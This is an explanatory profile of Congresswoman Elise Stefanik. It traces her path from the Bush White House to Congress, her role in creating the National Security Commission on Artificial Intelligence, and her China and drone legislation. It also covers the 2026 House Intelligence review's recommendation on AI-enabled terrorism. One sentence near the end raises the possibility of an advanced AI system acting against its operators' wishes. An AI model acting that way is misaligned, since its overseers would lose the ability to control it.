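# Elise Stefanik: from the Bush White House to Congress and its national-security committees

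## Who is Elise Stefanik, and how did she reach Congress?

Elise Stefanik is a Republican politician who has represented New York's 21st congressional district, in the far north of the state, in the US House of Representatives since January 2015. She leaves Congress in January 2027. She is known nationally for her years in the House Republican leadership and her support for Donald Trump. People who follow AI policy also know her for sponsoring the bill behind the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary independent body that studied AI and national security. She sponsored the bill in 2018, when she was 33 and in her second term. Before Congress, she had worked mostly in domestic policy, communications and campaigns.

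### How a House member shapes defence policy

A House member acting alone is one of 435 and has almost no power over the Pentagon. The House does its detailed work in committees, so a member's committee seats largely determine which subjects he or she can influence. Stefanik has sat on the Armed Services Committee, which writes defence policy law and oversees the Pentagon, and the Intelligence Committee, which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

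The Armed Services Committee divides its work among subcommittees, each covering a field such as military readiness or new military technology. A member of the House majority party chairs each committee and subcommittee. The chair picks the subjects of hearings, invites most of the witnesses and has a large say in which proposals go forward. The ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on the panel, leads that party's side and has much less control over the agenda.

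The committee's main instrument is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a yearly law that sets defence policy and authorises spending, while separate appropriations laws supply the money. Subcommittees draft the parts in their own fields, the full committee amends the whole and votes on it, and the House then does the same. Negotiators from the House and Senate then agree on a common text. Most bills die without a vote, but Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades. A member with a modest defence proposal will therefore usually try to get it written into the NDAA. A subcommittee chair is well placed to do so because she helps draft the bill from the start. Congress created the AI commission this way, in section 1051 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019.

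### Harvard and the Bush White House

Stefanik grew up near Albany, New York, where her parents own a plywood distributor. She entered Harvard in 2002, a year after the September 11 attacks, which she has said first made her consider a career in public service. She studied government and joined the university's Institute of Politics, which brings politicians and officials to campus and encourages students to go into public life. The fullest account of these years is *The Invention of Elise Stefanik* (Confessore, 2023), a critical New York Times profile for which she declined an interview. Confessore wrote that within weeks of arriving she was helping to run a study group for Ted Sorensen, President Kennedy's former speechwriter. She later wanted to be the institute's student president but settled for vice president, on a ticket with a friend, David Kaden. They promised every student a key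 to the institute's student office and won easily.

She also edited the editorial page of the student newspaper, the Harvard Crimson. Her columns are the earliest record of her views on security-related subjects, and the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Stefanik's time at Harvard* (2014) reviews several of them. In April 2005 protesters disrupted a careers panel on counterterrorism at which the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security were recruiting. Stefanik wrote that she was ashamed of her fellow students and called the protesters "blindly fanatical ideologues". In another column she asked students to support American troops whatever they thought of the Iraq war. The two columns discuss how students should argue and what they owe to soldiers, and contain little about policy. She also wrote an article on student political involvement with Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat who then ran the institute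 and later became a senator.

Stefanik graduated with honours in 2006 and went straight to work in George W. Bush's White House. At the institute she had reportedly found an ally in John Bridgeland, a former director of Bush's Domestic Policy Council, according to OPB's *4 things to know about Elise Stefanik, as VP rumors swirl* (2024). She got the job through a friend, another Harvard graduate, who worked for the council's new director and introduced Stefanik to the director. By Confessore's account, she moved to Washington the day after graduation to become the director's assistant. The George W. Bush Presidential Library's *Executive Office of the President* (2025) explains that the council coordinated domestic policymaking, advised the president and dealt with the federal departments.

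From there she moved to the office of Joshua Bolten, Bush's chief of staff. Accounts of her seniority differ. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Congresswoman Elise Stefanik*, a biography from her second term in Congress, says she helped oversee policy development on all economic and domestic issues. The White House staff list for June 30, 2008 describes her role more modestly, as "Executive Assistant to the Deputy Chief of Staff" on $56,400 a year, when the senior staff earned $172,200. Haupt (2011), a blogger, found the list in The Washington Post and reproduced it.

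Bolten had two deputies that summer, Joel Kaplan for policy and Joseph Hagin, and her title in the list fits either. Kaplan seems more likely, because the deputy for policy tracked the work of the other White House offices and passed issues up to Bolten and the president, which matches the biography's description, and because Kaplan later helped with her campaign. If so, both versions are roughly true, since at 23 she held a support job in an office that every domestic proposal passed through. She learned there how a White House moves a decision along, but the subjects were domestic and economic.

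### Think tanks, a web magazine and the 2012 campaign

Bush left office in January 2009. That year Stefanik founded American Maggie, a web magazine for conservative women named after Margaret Thatcher, the former British prime minister. She persuaded several prominent Bush alumni to join its board. The magazine published syndicated columns and essays by young women she knew, and lasted about six months, according to Confessore.

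Her experience of defence and foreign policy comes mainly from two Washington think tanks. She was director of communications at the Foreign Policy Initiative, a hawkish group that argued for a strong American role abroad. The group launched Defending Defense, a coalition of think tanks that warned against the "sequester", the automatic cuts to defence and other federal spending that Congress had written into a 2011 budget law. Her first work on defence policy was therefore about its funding, and her job was to present other people's arguments to the press. She also worked at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which focuses on national security and adversaries such as Iran. Her duties there are unclear, and the National Endowment for Democracy biography omits the job.

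Stefanik spent most of 2011 and 2012 on campaign work. She joined former Minnesota governor Tim Pawlenty's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. *Elise Stefanik*, an entry in Iowa State University's Archives of Women's Political Communication, lists her as his policy director, as does Confessore, while other accounts put her in charge of new media for his exploratory committee, the body a candidate sets up before formally entering a race. She may well have held one job after the other. In 2012 she was policy director for the Republican platform, the statement of positions the party adopts at its national convention.

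She then ran debate preparation for Paul Ryan, Mitt Romney's running mate. Ryan debated Joe Biden once, that October, on foreign and domestic policy, so her work would have covered Iran, Afghanistan and the defence budget as well as taxes and Medicare. Ryan became a mentor to her and was elected Speaker of the House three years later.

After Romney lost, the Republican National Committee set up a task force to find out why and hired Stefanik as an editor of its report. The report, which people in the party nicknamed the "autopsy", urged Republicans to back comprehensive immigration reform and run more women for office. Sally Bradshaw, a task force member, told Confessore that Stefanik had strongly favoured the immigration passage.

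These jobs gave her unusually good contacts for a 28-year-old but little experience in national security. She had never served in the armed forces, the Pentagon or an intelligence agency. Her knowledge of defence came from advocacy and debate briefings.

### The 2014 race

She chose to run far from Washington, in New York's 21st district, which stretches from the Canadian border to the area north of Albany and includes most of the Adirondacks. It is mostly rural, with small cities such as Plattsburgh and Glens Falls, and in 2014 it covered all or part of 12 counties. Roll Call's *How Elise Stefanik Became the Youngest Woman Ever Elected to Congress*, the most detailed account of the race, reports that a driver could get to Manhattan and back faster than across the district.

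Republicans had held this part of the state for more than a century before they lost it in a special election in 2009. Their nominee that year, Dede Scozzafava, faced a challenger from New York's small Conservative Party, dropped out days before the vote and endorsed the Democrat, Bill Owens, who won. Republican Matt Doheny, a businessman and former Wall Street investor, lost to Owens in 2010, when third-party candidates took votes from him, and again in 2012, by about two points.

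After the 2012 election, Stefanik moved to Willsboro, a town on Lake Champlain where her family had a summer home, and took a marketing job in the family firm. That December she met the National Republican Congressional Committee, the House Republicans' campaign organisation. In August 2013, at 29, she announced that she would run against Owens. WRVO (2014), a regional public radio station, reported that nobody had asked her to run. Bolten, Kaplan and Ed Gillespie, another senior Bush adviser, were already helping her, according to Roll Call's *Ex-Bush Aide Elise Stefanik Will Challenge Bill Owens #NY21* (2013), and she estimated that she would need at least $2 million.

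She spent the autumn driving a pickup truck to meet local party leaders, sometimes five hours each way to see half a dozen people. Ray Scollin, the Republican chairman in Franklin County, told Roll Call that many people he knew found the idea of her candidacy "laughable". In mid-January 2014, Owens announced that he would retire. An open seat was a far better prospect, so Doheny ran again. By the time he entered in late February, the district's Republican leaders had already endorsed her.

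Those endorsements did not settle the primary, and in early April Stefanik's own polling had Doheny 17 points ahead. On June 24 she beat him by 22 points, with 16,489 votes (60.8%) to his 10,620 (39.2%), according to the official count in Ballotpedia's *New York's 21st Congressional District elections, 2014*. Most of the outside money arrived between those two dates. American Crossroads, a political fund that former Bush adviser Karl Rove helped found, spent millions attacking Doheny, according to Roll Call, and had never before taken sides in a primary. A second group, with backers in finance, spent nearly $400,000 on advertising supporting her. Doheny put in $250,000 of his own money. On primary night he partly blamed the attack advertisements for his defeat, WRVO (2014) reported.

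He had a case, since the party chairmen had backed her for two months before the April poll and she was still well behind. The later advertising probably won her much of her later support. But outside groups do not usually spend that much on an unknown 29-year-old. Her Washington contacts helped to bring the money in, and her months on the road had given her a local party organisation before Doheny entered the race.

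The general election was easier. Stefanik faced the Democrat Aaron Woolf, a wealthy documentary maker, and the Green Party's Matt Funiciello, who owned a bakery. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Elise Stefanik*, her campaign centred on the economy and reducing partisanship, so defence was at most a secondary theme. She promised "new ideas and a new generation of leadership". In a television advertisement preserved in the Archives of Women's Political Communication's *Questions* (2014), she pledged to read every bill and post every vote on Facebook.

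Her worst moment came in late August, when she walked out of a news conference as a reporter pressed her on raising the Social Security retirement age. The next day she held another, ruled out changes for anyone over 50, and stayed until reporters had no more questions.

After the primary, Doheny was still the candidate of the small Independence Party and could have split the Republican vote yet again, but he endorsed Stefanik. The Conservative Party then nominated him for a judgeship in Brooklyn, the only way left under state law to take his name off the ballot. A poll in early September gave Stefanik a 13-point lead, and by the first week of October the national Democratic groups had pulled their advertising.

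On November 4, 2014, she won 55.1% of the vote to Woolf's 33.8% and Funiciello's 11%, in a district that Barack Obama had carried two years before. Iyengar (2014), in *Meet the youngest woman ever elected to Congress*, called her the first Republican to win the district in 21 years. This is true only if the district is identified by its number, 21, which belonged to a district around Albany before 2013. Republicans had not held the northern seat for five years.

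At 30, Stefanik became the youngest woman elected to Congress. The previous record holder, Elizabeth Holtzman, a New York Democrat who entered the House in 1973, was elected at 31. Stefanik held the record until 2018, when Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, also from New York, won a seat at 29.

The district Stefanik won included Fort Drum, a large Army base near Watertown and the home of the 10th Mountain Division, a light infantry division that the Army sent repeatedly to Iraq and Afghanistan. The NDAA authorises troop numbers, military pay and construction on bases, all of which matter to the towns around Fort Drum. Anyone who represents the district therefore has a local reason to want a place on the House Armed Services Committee, whatever their interest in new technology. New York has since redrawn the district and moved the Thousand Islands, on the St Lawrence River, out of it, but Fort Drum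 is still in the district.

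## What did she do on the Armed Services Committee, and how did the AI commission come about?

Stefanik joined the House Armed Services Committee when she took office in January 2015. She became vice chair of its Readiness subcommittee, which deals with training, maintenance and bases. This suited her because her district includes Fort Drum. She was also the only first-term member on the conference committee that negotiated that year's NDAA. Much of the argument was about the caps on defence spending in the 2011 budget law, whose cuts her old think tank had campaigned against. The negotiators got around the caps by moving ordinary Pentagon costs into a separate war fund. President Obama vetoed the bill in October, partly for that reason, and signed a cheaper version a month later.

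In January 2017, at the start of her second term, she became chair of the Emerging Threats and Capabilities subcommittee, which covered new military technology, cyber operations and special forces. She led it until the Democrats took control of the House two years later. The subcommittee's *H.R. 5515—FY19 National Defense Authorization Bill*, its share of the fiscal year 2019 NDAA, has 26 sections, on subjects including high-energy lasers, anti-drone work with Israel, ethics training for special operations troops and the destruction of old chemical weapons.

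The panel Stefanik chaired wanted the Pentagon to plan for closing its Strategic Capabilities Office, which looks for new uses for existing weapons, or for moving its work elsewhere. The enacted law added the option of keeping the office, as Thomas (2018) reported in *Trump Signs National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* for the American Institute of Physics.

Two of her hearings dealt closely with AI. In January 2018 the panel heard from think-tank specialists about China's pursuit of emerging technologies, six months after the Chinese government had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Congress then created the AI commission, and that December, in her last weeks as chair, she questioned Pentagon officials on how they were organising and paying for their own AI work.

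### The bill and her reasons for it

Stefanik introduced H.R. 5356, the *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (Bill Sponsor, 2018), on March 20, 2018. The bill provided for an independent commission of 11 people with up to $10 million from the defence budget. The commission was to work out how the United States could advance AI to meet its national security needs, "including economic risk". Most of the ten subjects the bill listed for it to consider concern competitiveness in some form: research investment, the recruitment of talent, foreign investment, shared training data, and ways to keep a technological lead.

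One of the ten was the risk from military use of AI, both American and foreign. The commission had to consider this risk under the law of war, which governs whom soldiers may attack and how much harm to civilians is acceptable. It also had to consider "escalation dynamics", the ways a small clash can grow into a large one, for example if automated systems on two sides react to each other faster than commanders can step in. A separate clause covered ethics. These clauses required only study, and nothing in the bill limited what the Pentagon could build or use.

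Her public case for the bill was about competition. Federal Times quoted her as saying that AI "will likely touch every aspect of our lives". She wanted the United States to become "the global leader" in developing it, for its security and economy. Her examples of AI were web search, image recognition, prediction models, self-driving cars and robots. FedScoop's *Stefanik bill calls for commission to study AI's national security benefits* adds that she wanted "actionable recommendations of what direction we need to take".

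Federal Times presented the bill as a way to prepare for "the threat posed by intelligent machines" and described her as warning that AI would revolutionise warfare, but the remarks it quoted from her did not mention a threat from the technology itself. She had written the dangers of AI into the bill, but in March 2018 she argued for it only on the grounds of competition.

The timing helped Stefanik. Jim Mattis, then defence secretary, had told lawmakers in February that AI was making him question what would happen to the nature of war. On March 15, Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, said that a national response to AI would need a push from Congress, led by a caucus or a single member who championed the issue. Stefanik introduced her bill five days later. That was too soon for Work to have prompted it, but both clearly saw the need for Congress to act, and he later became the commission's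 vice chair.

### From bill to section 1051

The bill had eight cosponsors, five Republicans and three Democrats, but it did not advance on its own. ProPublica's *H.R.5356* (2018) lists only referrals to committees and subcommittees after the bill's introduction, the last on May 22, the day the House took up the NDAA. When Stefanik introduced the bill, she said she expected it to go into that year's NDAA, according to Nextgov's *How Much Does Artificial Intelligence Threaten National Security?*.

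The AI commission was nearly a much smaller Pentagon review. The draft from Stefanik's own subcommittee, dated the first days of May, already covered AI in section 1051 but did not create a commission. It would have had the defence secretary review AI "for military applications", working through a Pentagon under secretary and the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. The list of subjects follows H.R. 5356 closely, often with "Department of Defense" in place of "United States", but omits four of the original ten: international trends, military risk, ethics and privacy.

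The panel Stefanik chaired most likely cut down her bill because of committee jurisdiction. The Speaker had referred H.R. 5356 to four committees besides Armed Services, and each could have claimed a say over a government-wide commission. A study run by the Pentagon fell under Armed Services alone. This explains the missing commission better than the missing risk clause, since the Pentagon could have studied the law of war and escalation itself.

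On May 9, two senators introduced their own bill. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, chaired the Senate counterpart to Stefanik's subcommittee, and Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, sat on the Commerce Committee. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018), raised the membership to 15 and spread the appointments across six congressional committees. It added subjects missing from Stefanik's, including workers who lose their jobs to AI, non-state groups that possess military AI, and "appropriate mechanisms for managing such technology". It also required public reports and gave dissenting commissioners the right to publish their views.

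The senators gave slightly different reasons in *Cortez Masto, Ernst Introduce Bill to Prepare U.S. for Advances* (Office of Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, 2018). Ernst spoke of Russia and China. Cortez Masto also wanted to stay ahead of China, but she wanted to build "guardrails" as well, so that the government would use AI responsibly. Stefanik's statement did not mention that concern.

Stefanik and Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat and her subcommittee's ranking member, then offered the commission as an amendment to the House's NDAA, with the same 15 appointments as the senators' bill. The House passed its NDAA on May 24 and the Senate its own on June 18, according to GovInfo's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018). C4ISRNET's *How Congress wants DoD to tackle AI and machine learning in 2019* (2018) reported that the negotiators' agreement,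 released on July 23, kept the commission. The House approved the agreement by 359 votes to 54 and the Senate by 87 to 10. President Trump signed it on August 13 at Fort Drum, in Stefanik's district.

| | H.R. 5356 (March) | Subcommittee draft (May) | Section 1051 as enacted (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Independent commission of 11 | The defence secretary | Independent commission of 15 |
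| Who appoints | Defence secretary 3; chair and ranking member of each Armed Services Committee 2 each | No appointments | Defence secretary 2; commerce secretary 1; the senior member from each party on six committees 1 each |
| Main subject | AI and national security, including economic risk | AI for the Pentagon's own needs | AI and the country's national security and defence needs |
| Military risk, law of war, escalation | Yes | No | Yes |
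| Ethics | Yes, for future uses in general | No | Yes, for national security and defence uses |
| First report | 180 days, to the president and Congress | 180 days, to the defence committees | 180 days, to the president and Congress |
| Full report | Yearly | Once, after a year | Yearly, and public |
| Money | Up to $10 million | None specified | Up to $10 million |
| End date | October 1, 2020 | None | October 1, 2020 |

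The enacted version is therefore close to her original bill in purpose, deadlines and funding, and close to the senators' bill in membership. The negotiators kept the clause on military risk almost word for word. The final text is otherwise narrower than either bill, because they tied nearly every subject to national security and defence and dropped her privacy clause and the senators' clause on displaced workers.

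The change in who appointed the commissioners probably mattered more than any single item on the list. H.R. 5356 would have had the Pentagon and the two Armed Services committees choose all of them. Under section 1051 they chose only six of the 15, while the commerce secretary and committees that deal with business, technology and intelligence chose the rest.

The law's other main AI provision, section 238, required the Pentagon to name a senior official to coordinate its AI work and write a strategy. *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, presents both provisions as evidence of a more robust American AI strategy that addresses ethics as well as competition with China. That fairly describes the text, though on ethics both sections mostly called for further work.

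### How much of the credit is hers?

Thomas called Stefanik "the key lawmaker behind" the provision, and the documents largely support him. Her bill came out seven weeks before the senators' bill, and the wording is nearly identical where the two cover the same subject. Unless both offices were working from an unpublished draft, the senators started from hers. She also chaired the panel most directly responsible for the subject and put her name to the amendment that turned the Pentagon study back into a commission.

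Langevin's share of the credit is harder to measure. An amendment from both the chair and the ranking member of a subcommittee seldom meets much resistance, so his support mattered a good deal. He later claimed equal credit in a 2021 press release, reproduced in Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, which says that "Stefanik and Langevin created the NSCAI in 2018". Stefanik says in the same release that she was proud to have worked with him to establish it. Langevin, a Democrat, and Stefanik, a Republican, had no obvious reason to exaggerate each other's part, so the release is decent evidence that they worked closely together, though it doesn't settle who did more.

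Ernst and Cortez Masto supplied the 15-member design and probably the requirement for public reports. Committee staff and the House's legislative lawyers normally draft such texts and must have done much of the work here, but the published versions list only members' names.

In December 2017 Senator Maria Cantwell and Representative John Delaney, both Democrats, had already proposed an advisory committee on AI under the Commerce Department. The five-part definition of AI in H.R. 5356, which ranges from a program that learns from data to a system "designed to think or act like a human", lightly reworks theirs. Stefanik contributed the focus on national security and, just as important, a bill that was certain to pass. She deserves more credit than anyone else for the commission's existence, and a smaller share for its final design.

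### What came of the commission

After Republicans lost the House in November 2018, Stefanik and Langevin swapped jobs. He became chair of the subcommittee, by then called Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities, and she was its ranking member for the next two years.

The commission was already running late. Its first report was due in February 2019, but appointments were still being made that winter. Multichannel News' *Mignon Clyburn Named to Artificial Intelligence Commission* reported that Frank Pallone, who became chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee only in January 2019, had picked Clyburn, a former communications regulator. The House Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities' next draft, *H.R. 2500—FY20 National Defense Authorization Bill*, proposed delaying the reports by 180 days and the closing date to March 1, 2021. Congress agreed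 to the new closing date and later extended it to October 2021.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. He also chaired the Defense Innovation Board in 2018, so he would have had a large part in the review even under the subcommittee's smaller plan. Other commissioners came from Amazon, Google, Oracle and Microsoft. They knew the technology far better than most officials did, but their companies also stood to gain if the government spent more on AI. H.R. 5356 set no rule about commissioners' business interests.

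The commission's legal status as an "independent establishment" in the executive branch also goes back to Stefanik's bill, H.R. 5356. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued for the commission's records, and the government argued that open-records law did not apply to the commission. In December 2019 a federal judge relied on that status in ruling that the law did apply. In June 2020 he ruled that the commission also had to open its meetings.

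The subcommittee heard testimony from Schmidt, Work and two other commissioners in September 2020, and the commission published its final report on March 1, 2021. Its main message was much like Stefanik's in 2018. "AI is going to reorganize the world. America must lead the charge," the commissioners wrote, as quoted by HSToday. On the subjects in the clause on military risk, they opposed a worldwide ban on AI-enabled weapons and urged the United States to declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons and to press Russia and China for the same commitment.

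The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted its proposals to become law. Its *Appendices and Blueprints* includes draft language that a member of Congress could put straight into a bill. The commissioners then spent their last six months helping to get the proposals adopted, mainly through the next NDAA, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

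The commission's recommendations reached the House Armed Services Committee mainly through Stefanik and Langevin. They had already worked to include several interim recommendations in the previous year's NDAA. In 2021 they offered 11 amendments based on the commission's proposals, and the committee adopted them all by voice vote, which suggests few members objected. By then Stefanik led the House Republican Conference and Langevin chaired the technology subcommittee, so he was probably better placed to handle the details.

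The amendments were mostly about how the Pentagon hires, buys and plans. One created a chief digital recruiting officer to attract people with technical skills. Another put the Pentagon's science and technology strategy on a four-year cycle and gave more weight to the ethical use of new technology. Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA* also mentions new contracting methods and readiness goals for AI. The final law, which President Biden signed that December, included the recruiting officer and a permanent requirement for the science strategy.

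In her statement on the amendments, she made much the same argument as she had three years earlier. She said that she and Langevin had set up the commission to keep the country from falling behind in its economy, technical workforce or military readiness, and her concern was still that a rival would get ahead.

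## What did she do on intelligence and China, and what did the 2026 review say about AI?

Stefanik joined the House Intelligence Committee in January 2017, the same month she took over the Emerging Threats and Capabilities subcommittee. Devin Nunes, the California Republican who then chaired the Intelligence Committee, welcomed her and three other new members in a statement from the House Intelligence Committee (2017). The committee's members see classified material and do much of their work in private, so her public record there is thinner than on Armed Services.

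She gave up her seat on the House Intelligence Committee when she expected to leave Congress for the United Nations, and Speaker Mike Johnson filled the committee without her. After the nomination fell through, the House raised the committee's limit from 25 members to 27 in June 2025 so that she could return, The Hill reported in *Johnson expands size of Intelligence panel to give Stefanik spot*. The Hill also mistakenly called her the panel's ranking member, a post held by Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat. She now sits on the subcommittee for defence intelligence and spy satellites and on the one for open-source intelligence, which agencies draw from public or commercially available information (House Intelligence Committee, *Open-Source Intelligence (OSINT) Subcommittee*).

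### The Russia investigation

Russia's interference in the 2016 election dominated her first two years on the committee. At a public hearing in March 2017, she asked FBI Director James Comey why the bureau had waited months to tell congressional leaders that it was investigating links between Trump's campaign and Russia. Comey said the matter was too sensitive.

On January 29, 2018, the House Intelligence Committee voted along party lines to release the "Nunes memo" (Pappas, 2018, *House Intel votes to release controversial surveillance memo to the public*). In this short document, the committee's Republican staff accused the FBI and the Justice Department of misleading a secret court to get permission to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The transcript of the committee's *Business Meeting* (2018) lists Stefanik as present, and she voted with the other Republicans.

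The FBI had "grave concerns" that the memo left out facts and was therefore inaccurate, and the Justice Department called its release "extraordinarily reckless", as quoted by the office of Nancy Pelosi, then the House Democratic leader. Adam Schiff, the committee's senior Democrat, told reporters that the majority had voted "to politicize the declassification process" (House Intelligence Committee, *Rep. Schiff Availability After Vote to Release Nunes Memo*, 2018). The Republicans also voted that evening against publishing the Democrats' reply, which came out nearly four weeks later.

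The memo's central complaint had some substance. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to wiretap Page. He found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had led the FBI to open the investigation, though many Republicans had taken the memo as proof that it had.

In March 2018 Stefanik voted with the majority to end the committee's Russia investigation and adopt a report that found no evidence of collusion. Democrats objected that Republicans were stopping before interviewing important witnesses or forcing reluctant ones to answer. That September she voted to make the interview transcripts available to the executive branch, including special counsel Robert Mueller, her spokeswoman told the Adirondack Daily Enterprise (*Stefanik votes to share interviews with Russia probe*, 2019). In February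 2019 she joined a unanimous vote to send the transcripts to Mueller.

In December 2025, she returned to the question she had asked Comey. She threatened to oppose that year's NDAA unless it required the FBI to tell Congress when it opens a counterintelligence investigation into a candidate for federal office, and Johnson agreed to include the requirement.

### China, drones and universities

Her best-known legislation on China concerns drones. DJI, a company based in Shenzhen, makes most of the drones Americans fly, including those used by many police and fire departments. In 2022 Stefanik introduced the Countering CCP Drones Act, named after the Chinese Communist Party, and she reintroduced it the next year with Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican. The bill would have put DJI on the Covered List, the Federal Communications Commission's register of communications equipment that poses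 a security risk. Because drones use radio, new models need the commission's approval before they can be sold, and the commission cannot approve equipment on the list.

The House passed the bill in September 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress put a softer version into section 1709 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, which President Biden signed on December 23, 2024. The law gave the national security agencies a year to decide whether drones from DJI and Autel, another Chinese maker, posed an unacceptable risk. If no agency decided, the commission had to list the companies. On December 22, 2025, a day before the deadline, the commission went further and listed all new foreign-made drones and their main components. Owners could keep flying the drones they had, and shops could keep selling models the commission had already approved.

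DJI's main reply is that nobody has shown its drones to be a danger. The company says users choose whether to share their flight data and can fly without an internet connection. It had also asked the government to carry out the review. Many police and fire departments objected that American drones cost more and often do less. Stefanik tried to address this in 2024 with the Drones for First Responders Act, which would have placed a tariff on Chinese drones, starting at 30%, and used the money to help emergency services and farmers buy other makes. It did not become law.

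DJI has a point about the evidence, since the public case against it is mostly about what could happen. Chinese law obliges companies to help the state's intelligence services, and a manufacturer can change a drone's software after selling it. A government can reasonably refuse that risk without proof of past spying. But the review was hardly a fair test of the company's products, because the ban would follow even if nobody carried out the review.

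Stefanik also charges that universities' openness lets the Chinese state collect research and technical knowledge. In May 2025 she and two Republican committee chairmen wrote to Harvard, her old university, demanding records of its partnerships with Chinese institutions, including some with military links. Witnesses before the Intelligence Committee have supported the general concern. At a July 2026 hearing, Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, listed campus espionage among China's activities in the United States. Stefanik's own warning about campuses at that hearing concerned influence campaigns. In a report she helped lead, the committee also cautioned against "overly broad measures" that could damage legitimate scientific collaboration.

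### The 9/11 review

That report came out of the committee's 9/11 review. On September 11, 2025, chairman Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican, and Himes announced a study of what had become of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations on intelligence, according to the House Intelligence Committee (2026). The commission had investigated the 2001 attacks and made 41 recommendations in 2004, on intelligence and other subjects. Crawford and Himes chose Stefanik to lead the review with Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat. They also wanted to know whether the agencies were ready for the next 25 years, so the review covered AI as well as counterterrorism.

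Much of the work took place in private. After a closed FBI briefing in May 2026, Crawford said AI was playing "a significant role" in attempted terror plots in the United States and ISIS and al Qaeda were using it for propaganda. Stefanik's statement on the same briefing covered four attacks that March and rising antisemitism but did not mention AI.

At the first of two public hearings, on May 20, 2026, the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman argued that budget cuts and staff losses were eroding the counterterrorism system built after 2001, and that good intelligence is of little use if political leaders will not act on it. *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11*, a summary of his testimony, misdates the hearing to 2025, before the review existed. In her opening statement, published in the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing to Review Progress on*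 (2026), Stefanik listed AI last among five threats, after drones, influence operations, cyberattacks and biological threats.

AI was more prominent at the second hearing, on July 21. Stefanik focused on the "failure of imagination" that the 9/11 Commission had blamed for the attacks and called for "preemptive moves" against adversaries, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing to Discuss the Next* (2026). Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's White House adviser on AI, testified that AI posed a similar challenge because the technology was moving faster than government and because private companies held the most important information about it.

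Stefanik asked Buchanan how hostile actors were using AI in cyber operations and how the country should prepare. He replied that AI was strengthening both attack and defence, and that both parties should want to keep America's lead and deny China the technology. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that the long focus on terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spying on American firms, according to Defense One (2026).

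The committee approved and released its report on August 31, 2026, at the memorial in Shanksville, Pennsylvania, where United Flight 93 crashed. *House Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan 9/11 Commission Review Report* (Byers, 2026) lists the report's 20 recommendations. Most concern how the agencies organise themselves, share information and train people. For example, the committee wanted a formal career path in counterintelligence, a complete biometric record of foreign visitors' arrivals and departures, and the renewal of Section 702, a lapsed law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies.

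### The "Black Swan" recommendation

Recommendation 11 in the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) is headed "Address 'Black Swan' Risks Posed by AI Advancement". The writer Nassim Taleb uses "black swan" to mean a rare event with extreme consequences that almost nobody expects, but the committee clearly does expect the danger it described.

The 2026 review's argument about AI starts from the 9/11 Commission's fear that terrorists would obtain nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons. Since 2001 the agencies have worked to keep terrorists from getting the equipment and expertise for such weapons. Frontier language models, the most capable of the systems behind chatbots, could supply some of that expertise. The committee warned that they might make it "significantly easier for any rogue actor" to plan and carry out more destructive attacks.

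AI laboratories train their models to refuse such requests, for example for help building a biological weapon. The committee judged that this kind of misuse is "difficult to fully control" while the models' underlying abilities grow so quickly. It also noted that the knowledge used to develop vaccines and detect disease can help someone develop or modify a harmful organism, so a laboratory cannot remove everything dangerous from a model without losing much that is useful.

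The committee's recommendation is much vaguer than its warning. It said that no single approach would work and that agencies and policymakers "must carefully consider" how to keep AI tools from rogue actors, but it gave no agency the job, set no deadline and proposed no law. In the same paragraph it urged the intelligence agencies to speed up their own "responsible adoption" of advanced AI for collecting and analysing intelligence and for warning of attacks. It asked for rigorous testing, human oversight and protections for privacy and civil liberties in the agencies' own use of AI, but did not ask for tests of the commercial models that a terrorist might use.

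Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee's Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* mocked this gap, asking what specific measure the country could take to prevent an AI disaster and answering, "It's a mystery." The criticism is fair for recommendation 11, since the committee offered no definite ideas for stopping terrorists from using AI, but it was more specific about how the government could use AI. It called for shared computer systems with AI from trusted suppliers in recommendation 4, and asked in recommendation 8 whether AI could help reduce needless classification of documents. In recommendation 20, it called for more money for the government's technology investors and research offices, and for a new unit to connect companies with the intelligence agencies.

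Recommendation 11 also addresses only people's misuse of AI, not the possibility that an advanced system might act against its operators' wishes, which worries many AI safety researchers.

### Her own words, and her record since 2023

All of this is the committee's joint text, for which Stefanik shares responsibility with Crawford, Himes and Gottheimer. The recommendation is mainly about terrorists, but Stefanik emphasized rival states in her remarks at Shanksville. She said the review's work on "the emergence of AI, influence campaigns, and cyber operations" by China, Russia and Iran had been particularly important, according to her statement on the House Intelligence Committee's website. In her prepared statements at the two hearings, she listed AI and biological threats separately, and none of the three statements mentioned the possibility of a chatbot helping someone build a weapon.

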